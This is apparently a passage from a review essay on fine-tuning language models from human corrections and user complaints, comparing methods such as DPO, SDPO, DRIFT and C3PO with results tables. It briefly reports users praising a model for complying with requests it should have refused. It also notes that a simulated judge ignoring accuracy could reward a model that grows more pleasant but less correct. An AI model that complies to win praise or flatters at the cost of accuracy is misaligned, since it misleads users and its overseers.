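ChrF and the version of COMET used in the terminology study both score a translation against the post-edit. Such scores can rank a worse model higher, as the Amazon experiment by Dhaipule and colleagues shows. Editors in that experiment had corrected an older system's translations and kept much of its wording. SFT on these corrections raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the post-edit, from 37.4 to 45.8, but barely raised the share of translations that passed every quality check. StalePO, the method with the largest gain in quality, had the lowest BLEU score, 36.4.

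One reason was that the post-edits used a formal Hindi word for "enter", while the company's style guide asks for the English word in Hindi script. A model that followed the guide lost points for differing from the correction.

The shop would have the same problem if it scored a retrained assistant by how closely its replies matched old corrections. It would do better to check whether new replies give the right refund period and have people judge the rest.

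Amazon's test sentences came from a different period than the training data, which makes this a somewhat harder test of the second level than a random split. The choice of corrections may also have affected the results. StalePO's gain was much larger for Hindi, where the team kept only post-edits that modernised the style or fixed punctuation, than for Turkish, where it kept them all. A consistent set of corrections is probably easier to learn from, but the Turkish translations were also better to begin with and the Turkish training set was smaller, so this comparison doesn't show whether consistency helped.

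### Effects on other tasks

The third level is whether corrections on one task affect another. An early study of image descriptions offers some evidence, including signs of a downside. Yu and colleagues had annotators fix mismatches between text and picture in about 1,400 responses from Muffin, a model that answers questions about images. They trained the model on pairs of original and corrected responses, using a form of DPO that gives corrected segments five times the weight of unchanged ones. They also fine-tuned it on VQAv2, a dataset of human answers to questions about images.

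The table shows the share of responses with at least one invented detail, according to human judges.

| Training | MHumanEval | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 68.8% |
| VQAv2 only | 65.1% | 58.3% |
| VQAv2 and corrections, ordinary DPO | 57.5% | 54.2% |
| VQAv2 and corrections, weighted DPO | 55.5% | 52.1% |

Half of the improvement on MHumanEval came from training on VQAv2, before the model saw any corrections. Giving extra weight to corrected segments added two percentage points, or three of the 146 test responses. The hallucination rate fell by 26% when all kinds of invented detail are counted. The 34.8% reduction reported in the abstract counts only invented objects.

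Still, a model trained on only 200 corrections invented details about as often as one trained on 2,200 rankings of whole answers from another project.

On LLaVA Bench, where GPT-4 grades general answers about images, the conversation score rose from 89.3 to 93.1, but the scores for detailed description and complex reasoning fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and from 97.7 to 91.6, respectively. Yu and colleagues call the model's helpfulness comparable to the original's, but a model that has learned to avoid false details may also leave out some true ones. VQAv2 scores aren't evidence of carry-over to a new task, because VQAv2 was part of the training.

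Image models often mention objects that usually go with a scene, such as people in a street, even when the picture has none. Corrections might teach a model to avoid this error more generally. For typical objects, the corrected model's error rate was 1.7 percentage points higher in the matching scenes than overall, compared with 5.0 to 9.2 points for four other models. This suggests that it relied less on such associations, but the comparison leaves out Muffin, the model before correction, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the corrections.

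The same corrections also helped LLaVA, a model that hadn't written the original answers. The number of invented details fell by 13.8%, and the share of responses containing any fell by 5.9%. These reductions were much smaller than Muffin's, as one would expect if models make different mistakes.

### Corrections with reasons attached

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected corrections on a much wider range of tasks, including science questions and work in 14 programming languages and 13 human languages. Several annotators commented on each response, and a separate group then edited it to address the comments. This produced 14,461 edited responses.

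The team at Nvidia trained one model to comment on answers and another to revise them based on the comments, rather than training the answering model directly on these edits. The table shows how this affected the answers of Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, which has simple requests, and Arena-Hard, which has harder ones.

| Treatment of the answer | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
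| Left unedited | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Same model prompted to criticise and edit itself | 64.6 | 84.6 |
| Trained editor without comments | 67.4 | 84.5 |
| Trained commenter and editor, SFT only | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Trained commenter and editor, SFT and reinforcement learning | 62.8 | 87.0 |

The Arena-Hard scores have a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the differences between these rows are uncertain. The full system's effect was clearer on a weaker model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, whose Arena-Hard score rose from 62.4 to 74.8.

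The editor without comments most closely matches a user's correction log, where the reason for a change is usually missing. It gave the best result on easy requests but no gain on hard ones. A comment can point to a flaw in a long technical answer that an editor working from the answer alone may miss.

After SFT, which trained it by imitation, the editor also returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments described clear problems. Wang and colleagues think this happened because human editors keep most of the original text, so copying it gives a low loss on most tokens. They therefore trained a reward model to prefer good edits over both unchanged answers and edits that ignored the comments. Reinforcement learning with this reward model stopped the copying.

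In a small test, human annotators compared the plain model with an enlarged version of the system, which generated several answers and picked the best. They preferred the enlarged system in 16 of 44 usable comparisons and the plain model in 7, and rated the other 21 about even. If the two were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 16 to 7 would happen by chance about 9% of the time.

Finally, the team trained models to imitate the enlarged system's answers, so that they could answer well without a separate editor. Nemotron's own Arena-Hard score rose from 85.0 to 88.4. The system had chosen the training answers from several candidates, so this gain doesn't measure the effect of the human edits alone.

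HelpSteer3's corrections and benchmarks both cover many tasks, so it shows that a broad set of corrections can help with a broad range of new requests. It doesn't test tasks that the corrections left out, compare different users' preferences, or follow repeated rounds of correction.

### Other people's standards

Writing is a good test of the fourth level, whether corrections carry over to other users, because competent writers disagree about what good writing is. In Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu's *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), 18 professional writers edited 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and literary non-fiction that three language models had written. They removed clichés, needless explanation and overwrought description, among other things.

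Three experts edited the same 50 paragraphs. One made an average of 9.4 changes per paragraph, and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. The overlap between the passages they chose to edit was 0.57, where 1 is complete agreement. It fell to 0.23 when edits counted as matching only if the editors also gave the same reason. A log that pools such edits mixes several standards, even when all the editors are experts.

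Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used a larger version of this collection to train a model that judges writing. It learned from 1,000 pairs of original and edited paragraphs, with quality scores for each. They tested this model and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model without this training, on five sets of comparisons where guessing would be right half the time.

| Test set | What it compares | Pairs | Trained judge | o3 |
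|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI texts | 1,120 | 99.8% | 67.7% |
| Art or Artifice | Human and AI texts, or two AI texts | 144 | 80.6% | 85.4% |
| LAMP | New paragraphs from the same project | 1,206 | 72.6% | 41.4% |
| Style Mimic | Two human texts | 300 | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| LM Arena | Two AI texts, rated by the public | 1,959 | 51.0% | 59.6% |

The reported overall accuracy of 74.3% is an average with every test set weighted equally. It is 70.0% when the sets are weighted by their number of pairs. The near-perfect score on Synthetic Mirror may also have little to do with quality, because a commercial detector of AI text scored 100% on the same set.

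The judge's result on LAMP shows that it learned from the professional writers' edits. However, it did no better than o3 on texts by two human writers, and it predicted the public's ratings barely better than chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that those ratings are broader and noisier. Voters may have cared more about whether an answer was correct than how it was written.

The lessons from the edits carried over to other trained writers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to find weak passages in a draft and rewrite them, following the recorded edits. Each model produced 20 revisions of a draft, and the trained judge discarded any that it scored below the original. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random remaining revision and the one the judge scored highest. On average, the draft ranked 2.26, the random revision 2.09 and the highest-scored revision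 1.58, where 1 is best. The trained editor alone helped only slightly, and most of the gain came from having a judge choose among many attempts.

The favourite also ranked first for product marketing, which is some evidence for the third level because the training edits included no writing of that kind. The evidence for the fourth level is narrower because the nine writers were recruited from graduate writing programmes, and the people who made the training edits had a similar background. The study did not collect new corrections to the improved drafts, so the fifth level remains untested.

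A hospital or clinic would also need to separate shared standards from individual habits. Jeong and colleagues label each edit as global (it would suit most clinicians) or personal, such as a preference for bullet points. Before training, they undo the personal edits and any that the records don't support. Their method is promising, but GPT-5.5 wrote the training edits because real clinicians' edits to such products are not public. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits and found them all reasonable. This suggests the edits are realistic, but it doesn't show that a model trained on one group of clinicians' corrections would suit another group.

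### Edited answers in repeated training

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes repeated rounds of training in which some of the preference data came from annotators' edits. These rounds are an example of the fifth level, but they don't test it, because each round also added new preference rankings and new SFT examples, and the benchmark results are for the finished models. A fair test would run the same rounds with and without the edited responses, then check whether fixes from the first round remained after the last.

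## Do complaints and corrections from ordinary chats work as well?

Complaints from ordinary chats can improve a model, but less consistently than careful corrections do, and much of the gain depends on who writes the better answer. An employee who edits a draft supplies both the rejected and the chosen response for a preference pair. A chat user more often writes "that's wrong" and waits for another try, which leaves the pair without a chosen response. Either a model writes that response, and may write it badly, or the training has to use a method that doesn't need one.

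### What a complaint contains

Suppose the shop's employee asks for the reply in a chat window instead of editing a draft. If the reply gives a refund period of 30 days, the employee could write "it's 14 days", "the refund period is wrong" or just "that's wrong". Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much each kind of message helps. They took strong answers to hard questions, mostly about code and maths, and had a model plant one error in each. In one example, the error removes the condition from a command to delete inactive accounts, so the command deletes every account. Two models then tried to improve the damaged answers. The table shows how often they removed the error, according to a judge model.

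| What the message tells the model | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a request to improve | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even a bare complaint helps a model fix its answer. But after such a complaint, Qwen3-8B still left the error in place four times out of ten, and a developer who used those answers as chosen responses would be training on pairs in which both answers are wrong.

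Software also has to find the complaints. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in more than 100 conversations. These came from LMSYS, where people mostly test models against each other, and WildChat, a log of chats that users of a free GPT service agreed to share. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback of some kind, counting rephrased requests and requests for clarification. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages with feedback when asked to pick them out, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

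A genuine complaint may still apply to only one person. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it to be vegan has added a requirement, and the first recipe may be fine for other people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort complaints from real chats, and it classified 47.9% as applying to anyone asking the same question. A human annotator checked a sample of these classifications and agreed with 86.1% of them.

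### People mark the faults and the model rewrites

Asking people to mark the faulty passage removes some of this uncertainty. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. For each question, annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in two answers, ticked reasons such as "It's too wordy", and chose the better answer overall.

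Llama then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, keeping its earlier edits. An answer with three disliked passages becomes a chain of four versions. Each version is paired with the one before it and marked as the better of the two, which gives three preference pairs. If a step changed too much, the researchers discarded the chain and generated a new one. The 277 annotated responses produced 1,303 stepwise edits.

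The researchers trained copies of the same Llama model on different selections from this material. Four people compared the resulting models' answers, and the researchers turned their choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

| Training data | Number of pairs | Human Elo score | Gap to the best model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
| SFT on the final versions | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 |
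| A/B choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| First edit over original | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Final version over original | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Sample of the stepwise edits | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | – |

Stepwise edits scored 169 points higher than A/B choices, which means winning about 73% of comparisons. The interval runs from 51% to 81%, so the advantage could be large or almost nothing. The human scores come from 263 comparisons on 40 held-out prompts, too few to distinguish the four kinds of edited pair. A model judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts and gave a similar order. It scored training on first edits at 1435, well below the 1602 for training on an equally large sample from the whole chains. Training on all 1,303 pairs scored only 27 points higher than training on that sample, so the variety of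 the edits probably mattered more than their number.

Marking passages took little extra time. Annotators needed 455 seconds per pair of answers when they marked passages, compared with 419 seconds for an A/B choice alone, because reading two long answers took most of the effort either way. They agreed moderately on which answer was better but hardly at all on which passages to mark.

The choice of loss mattered a lot. Plain DPO on the stepwise pairs could make the model break down ("catastrophic degeneration" in the paper). The researchers tried four losses on each kind of pair and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. APO-down, which lowers the probability of both responses but lowers the rejected one's more, did best on every kind of edited pair. DPO did best only on the A/B choices. This fits the earlier evidence that nearly identical responses are risky for DPO.

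SFT on the final versions had no effect, perhaps because Llama had written them itself and could already produce most of what they contained. The useful information was in the comparison between versions. But nobody checked that each step was an improvement, and the researchers point out that a partly corrected answer may be less consistent than the original. Their annotators were also paid to read closely, unlike most people in a chat.

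### A new answer takes the place of the missing one

Real chats offer far more data, with less care behind each complaint. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, built preference pairs from WildChat without asking anyone for annotations:

1. GPT-4o reads each user message and looks for nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision or a factual objection.
2. It summarises what the user wanted, for example a shorter and more direct answer.
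3. The conversation up to the criticised answer becomes the prompt, and that answer becomes the rejected response.
4. GPT-4o writes the chosen response with the summary as an extra instruction, along with a reminder that the response should be safe.

Several of these steps introduce noise. GPT-4o's dissatisfaction labels agreed only moderately with human experts' labels (a kappa of 0.50), although the experts agreed with each other about as much. In a sample of 500 pairs, just over 70% of GPT-4o's new answers fitted the user's summarised wishes. Shi and colleagues kept all 20,281 pairs anyway.

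They also made a second version of the data in which the model being trained writes the chosen response with the summary and the rejected response without it. These models followed the summary only about half the time, so a judge removed the failures. For each version, they trained with SFT on the chosen responses and then with DPO.

For comparison, Shi and colleagues trained the same models on prompts from UltraFeedback, with no real users involved. GPT-4o or the model itself wrote several answers, and GPT-4o picked the best. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

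| Model | Untrained | UltraFeedback, GPT-4o's answers | WildFeedback, GPT-4o's answers | UltraFeedback, own answers | WildFeedback, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3 | 32.5 | 34.9 | 27.2 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3 | 22.9 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 28.8 | 30.1 |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 40.6 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 42.6 |

Most of the improvement also came from training on UltraFeedback, which doesn't use user complaints. Models trained on WildFeedback scored 1.3 to 4.3 points higher than those trained on UltraFeedback in five of the six comparisons, and lower in the sixth. The higher scores may be due to WildFeedback's prompts, which are longer and often include several turns of conversation, rather than to the complaints.

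Shi and colleagues also tested the models on requests from users who had contributed nothing to the training data, which is the fourth level of carry-over. Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback beat the version trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of these cases and lost in 38.8%. When the judge also saw what the user had wanted, the share of wins rose to 50.8%. This is an easy test of new users, because the researchers picked requests whose preferences were typical of their group.

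GPT-4o is a stronger writer than the models trained on its responses, so some of the gain comes from imitating a better model. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same labelled conversations without a stronger model to write responses. Complaints appear in 12% of these conversations and signs of satisfaction in 5%.

The method starts with 491 real pairs, in which a user criticised an answer and was then satisfied with its revision. After training on these pairs, the model writes a replacement for every criticised answer, with the user's complaint and an instruction to improve in its prompt. The replacement becomes the chosen response, and the criticised answer stays the rejected one. The model trains on these new pairs with DPO, then writes fresh replacements for a second round.

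Wang and colleagues compared this method with two other ways of building preference pairs. SPIN uses answers that satisfied users as the chosen responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. In IterDPO, the model writes both responses but is given the complaint only when writing the chosen one. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters after two rounds of training on the full data. The AlpacaEval figures are again adjusted for length.

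| Training | 7B, WildBench | 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 14B, WildBench | 14B, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 39.7 | 55.1 | 43.6 |
| The 491 real pairs only | 49.1 | 42.1 | 54.9 | 45.8 |
| SPIN | 37.9 | 29.0 | 44.0 | 30.9 |
| IterDPO | 46.2 | 37.1 | 51.4 | 37.9 |
| DRIFT | 51.7 | 42.7 | 58.3 | 44.9 |

DRIFT gained about three points on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. But on AlpacaEval 2, the 491 real pairs account for nearly all of the smaller model's gain, and the larger model did slightly better before DRIFT's two rounds than after. The paper's higher figure for the smaller model, a 9-point gain, comes from the version of AlpacaEval that doesn't adjust for length, and the model's WildBench answers had become about 10% longer. IterDPO did better with a smaller set of 4,000 samples but still trailed DRIFT on WildBench.

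SPIN probably failed because it taught newer models to prefer answers by older versions of ChatGPT. DRIFT used answers from those older systems as the rejected ones and answers from Qwen2.5 as the chosen ones, so its success may come partly from teaching the model to move away from an older system's style, whatever the user complained about. When Wang and colleagues replaced the criticised answers with ones that GPT-4 had rated poorly, the 14B model did at least as well, reaching 59.3 on WildBench. Using randomly chosen old answers as the rejected ones, and comparing the results, would show how much the complaints contribute.

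Their proof that training improves the model assumes that some of the new answers are better than the criticised ones. The method doesn't check this, and for the refund question it would often be false, because an assistant told only "that's wrong" may well replace 30 days with 21, which is no better.

### Learning from the next message without a pair

A third approach doesn't need a second answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the fact that a model often behaves better once it has read the user's reaction. They run the same model over its old answer twice, once with the original prompt and once with the user's next message added as a hint. Each token then receives a score, called its advantage:

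advantage of token i = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the answer and o is the user's next message. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only". When the model is shown this objection, it is less likely to continue after "YES", so training penalises the extra words and keeps the answer.

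In the refund reply, suppose the model gives "30" a probability of 60% at first and 3% after reading "it's 14 days". The advantage of "30" is then log(0.03 / 0.6), or about −3. The words "Refunds take" are equally likely in both runs, so their advantage is zero. This avoids some of DPO's trouble with nearly identical responses, because no second text pushes the probability of the shared words in the other direction. If the user only says "that's wrong", though, the model might lower "30" to 20% without any information that 14 is right.

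Kleine Buening and colleagues call the method self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO) because the model learns to imitate how it responds when it has the hint. They trained four models on about 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, using the raw messages and none of the generated answers. The table gives scores before and after training.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B after SFT | Olmo3-7B after DPO |
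|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 34.3 → 35.2 | 50.4 → 51.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 80.2 → 80.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, maths and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 8.2 → 10.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 23.7 → 24.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

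Most of the changes are small gains, many of them around a point or less. Qwen3-4B is an exception, with a gain of 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and the only sizeable decline, from 9.0 to 7.8 in maths and coding. SFT on the logged answers cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the gain didn't come from copying them. The comparisons don't include DPO on the same conversations, so it's unclear whether SDPO learns more from them than DPO would.

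Kleine Buening and colleagues also tried training on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen at random rather than for complaints. Qwen3-8B still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval but lost 0.6 in maths and coding. The method can work with unselected data partly because irrelevant messages have little effect. When a user asks for an email and then types "What is 27*4?", the advantages of the email's words are close to zero. Some changes of subject produce slightly positive advantages, so the method occasionally treats a change of subject as a sign of mild satisfaction.

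The form of the hint also matters. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on maths problems with hints from a larger one. Some hints were complete reference solutions. Others were step-by-step critiques of the model's own attempt, with the correct steps copied word for word and the first wrong one rewritten. With 12 attempts at each of 30 test problems, the model solved 30.6% after training with reference solutions and 35.8% after training with critiques. Reinforcement learning based only on whether the final answer was right reached 19.7%.

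Even the correct steps in a reference solution are worded differently from the model's answer, so using the solution as a hint lowers the probability of good text along with bad. Critiques that marked a step "This step is correct" instead of copying it had the same effect. If this holds outside maths, a light correction should make a better hint than a complaint or a full rewrite, because it repeats what was right and changes only what was wrong. But the evidence is thin. The test had 30 problems, Kara and Ersoy reported each method's best result on them during training, and a model with access to the solutions wrote the critiques.

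### Adapting to one user's taste

Kleine Buening and colleagues' paper also uses SDPO to adapt models to individual users, all of them simulated. In the first test, Qwen3-4B summarised online posts for a user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. Qwen3-8B played the user, commented briefly on each summary, and later judged the results. It preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges, and in over 95% after 200.

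Training with SDPO matched or slightly beat the original model with the user's preferences written into its prompt. A developer who already knows what a user likes could therefore get much the same result without training. SDPO is more useful when nobody has stated the preferences.

In another run, the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 exchanges, and the model's responses soon changed to match. A longer test with Qwen3-8B introduced three compatible preferences, each for 500 exchanges: no emojis, no filler praise, and direct answers with little formatting. The model learned each new preference and kept the earlier ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the user and the judge in this test because smaller models were too unreliable in either role.

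These tests are much cleaner than real chats. The simulated users were told to comment only on their listed preferences, so their messages contained no changes of subject, new requests or mistaken complaints. The same model played user and judge, and the judge was told to ignore factual accuracy, so a model that became more pleasant but less correct would still have scored well.

### Is chat feedback too noisy?

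Liu and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with real conversations. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite criticised answers using the users' complaints, then trained two older 7B models on 20,000 of these rewrites with SFT. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini also answered the same requests without seeing the complaints, and answered random requests. The table shows the results for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 mostly short questions, and the WildBench requests are longer and harder.

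| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, answered afresh | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Criticised requests, answered afresh | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Criticised requests, rewritten with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training with the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench but the worst of the three kinds of training on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. With LMSYS conversations, using the complaint again lowered both WildBench scores, and it raised only Vicuna's score on MT-Bench.

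Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints may help with easy tasks but not hard ones, or that they teach a model to guess at unspoken wishes when it should follow clear instructions. The second explanation seems more likely to me because the model is given the original request without the complaint and learns to produce an answer that already addresses the complaint. In the pasta recipe example, it would learn to answer a plain request with a vegan dish.

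Praise was no safer as a signal. Requests whose answers users praised were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. KTO, which trains on individual good and bad answers instead of pairs, gave mixed results with this feedback.

Liu and colleagues had found that a reward model preferred the complaint-based rewrite to the fresh answer in only 19% of cases, or 48% when it was also given the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who wrote their paper partly as a reply, argue that the evaluation is at fault. They repeated this kind of comparison on 1,000 real complaints. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and Qwen3-8B in 53% and 26%. In cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred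 that revision just 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B.

The figures for real chats are uncertain because human annotators agreed only weakly with the labels marking which answers had fixed the problem (a kappa of 0.24). The planted errors give firmer evidence, with a kappa of 0.81. On these, the judge recognised the repaired answer in 54.6% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 80.9% for Qwen3-8B. It did worst on errors that a model of similar strength couldn't find unaided. Similarly, Shi and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4o often preferred an ordinary answer to one that met the user's wishes until it was given a list of those wishes.

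Model judges therefore probably undervalue what complaints add, which affects most of the benchmarks in this section. This doesn't refute the WildBench losses, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revision without training any models, and they first removed complaints that applied to only one user. Liu and colleagues trained on those complaints too.

Filtering out poor examples seems to help. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), training on rewrites guided by users' messages worked better than training on rewrites from scratch. But without a reward model to filter the examples, the gains shrank to 2.5 points on a user-based evaluation and 3.3 on standard ones. A reward model with the bias just described would also remove some of the best repairs, so it would make sense to include the complaint in its input.

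### Which tasks improved

DRIFT's results are the most informative here because Wang and colleagues report WildBench scores by type of request. The scores are for the 7B model after two rounds on the full data.

| Type of request | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 45.0 | 50.3 | 5.3 |
| Maths | 47.1 | 50.6 | 3.5 |
| Creative | 50.1 | 52.5 | 2.4 |
| Information seeking | 50.7 | 52.4 | 1.7 |
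| Reasoning | 51.8 | 53.2 | 1.4 |

Coding improved most, perhaps because a user who runs faulty code can paste in the error message, which is far more precise than "that's wrong". With SDPO, by contrast, all four models improved at chat and following instructions, but in maths and coding two improved slightly, one stayed level and one got worse. Creative writing improved for two models and hardly changed for the other two.

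The results also conflict on long, demanding requests. Both methods started from complaints in WildChat, but DRIFT raised WildBench scores, while Liu and colleagues' rewrites lowered them relative to fresh answers. The studies used different base models, losses and writers for the new answers, so we can't tell which of these differences caused the conflict.

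## When does a correction spread too far, or not far enough?

After training on a correction, a model may apply it where it doesn't belong, or only to questions that closely resemble the original. Once the shop's employee has corrected the refund time from 30 days to 14, the assistant should also answer 14 days when a customer asks, "When will I see my money?" If a return arrives on 1 March, the assistant should promise repayment by 15 March. It should still say that the warranty on headphones lasts 30 days.

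The preference pair records only that 14 was better than 30 in one reply, which would fit a change to refunds, to every deadline at the shop, or to every number 30. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) calls the set of inputs that an edit should affect its scope, and says that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) lists the related problem that some edits have many unknown consequences. For example, if the help page tells customers to wait a month before complaining about a late refund, someone at the shop has to decide whether to change that advice too.

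Training also makes "30" less likely after "Refunds take", and 30 is the right answer for the warranty. So the warranty answer can go wrong either because 14 has become more likely or because 30 has become less likely.

### A hundred rules with limits

Stephan and colleagues measured how often feedback spreads too far. They used 100 pieces of feedback, half of which they wrote themselves and half of which GPT-4 wrote. Each applies only in some situations. One asks the model to answer specific Python coding questions with nothing but code. For each piece of feedback, they built the training data as follows:

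1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts for which the feedback might matter.
2. It writes in-scope prompts for each category, such as a request for a basic queue in Python.
3. It also writes near-scope prompts, which look similar but should get the usual kind of answer. One asks whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.
4. The researchers add out-of-scope prompts from a public dataset, such as a question about when the Haitian revolution began.
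5. Mistral-7B-Instruct answers every prompt, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback.

The revisions serve as the chosen responses, so no person corrected any text. Their method, C3PO, combines three losses:

loss = DPO loss on in-scope pairs + λ₁ × SFT loss on out-of-scope answers + λ₂ × SFT loss on near-scope answers

The SFT terms train the model to keep giving the answers it gave before. The near-scope prompts matter most for teaching the model where the correction stops applying, because a model that dropped its explanations whenever someone mentioned Python would do badly on them.

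The in-scope score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the trained model follows the feedback much better than the original. The out-of-scope score is the average size of the change, in either direction, across near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, and should be close to 0. GPT-4 judged most of the answers.

| Method | Adherence in scope | Change out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
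| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| SFT on the revisions | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| SFT on the revisions and the unchanged answers | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Plain DPO | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Plain DPO seems to have changed irrelevant answers more than it improved relevant ones, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the score for relevant answers but add up in the score for irrelevant ones. DPO's 0.52 on irrelevant answers may therefore include damaged text as well as feedback applied where it doesn't belong.

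C3PO's extra terms also raised in-scope adherence from 0.33 to 0.56, which is surprising because they were meant to hold the model back. They probably kept the model's writing intact while DPO pushed the rejected answers down, much as an SFT term can limit likelihood displacement. Adding the unchanged answers to SFT, which doesn't push any answers down, lowered adherence.

C3PO's SFT terms only train the model to keep one sampled answer likely for each prompt. A stricter version, which trained the model to match the original model's probabilities for every possible token at every position, substantially reduced adherence on in-scope prompts. The same adapter weights produce answers to both in-scope and out-of-scope prompts, so fixing every probability on one set limits how much the model can change on the other. Stephan and colleagues suggest that some subtle changes on irrelevant prompts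 may even help.

A correction log would probably give worse results, for two reasons. The experiment's test prompts came from the same categories as its training prompts, so it doesn't show how C3PO handles an unfamiliar kind of near miss. Each piece of feedback was also a stated rule. The phrase "For specific Python coding questions" specifies where the rule applies, whereas an edit that only changes 30 to 14 would leave GPT-4 to infer it. The shop could have a model draft a few questions about refunds, exchanges and warranties, and ask the employee which ones the correction covers.

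### Preferences in the prompt

Better models haven't solved the problem with prompting. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) gave recent models a list of user preferences, only some of which suited the request. Gemma 4 31B correctly labeled 99% of the unsuitable preferences on one benchmark when labeling was its only task. It still used those preferences when asked to write the response, scoring 9.44 for leakage on a scale from 1 to 10.

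Asking Gemma for the labels before the answer reduced its leakage to 1.83, but also lowered its score for following suitable preferences from 8.23 to 6.81. Stephan and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they asked Mistral to reason first. The smaller Ministral 3 8B labelled preferences less accurately when it also had to answer. It correctly rejected only 19% of unsuitable preferences, compared with 84% when labelling was the whole task.

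To find out why, Jang and colleagues measured the difference between the log-probabilities of the labels "Apply" and "Suppress". Announcing that an answer would follow was enough to move this difference towards "Apply", though suitable preferences still scored higher than unsuitable ones. Subtracting a constant from the difference reduced leakage and largely preserved the wanted personalisation. A shop that keeps corrections in the prompt could try the simpler approach of using a separate call to decide whether each correction applies and leaving out those that don't.

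### A learned word turns up elsewhere

Facts can also spread too far. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), a model learned the false statement that mammals came to earth 79 million years ago. It then used 79 for the running speed of mammals and the distance they travelled. An assistant that gives 14 days for the warranty would make the same kind of mistake.

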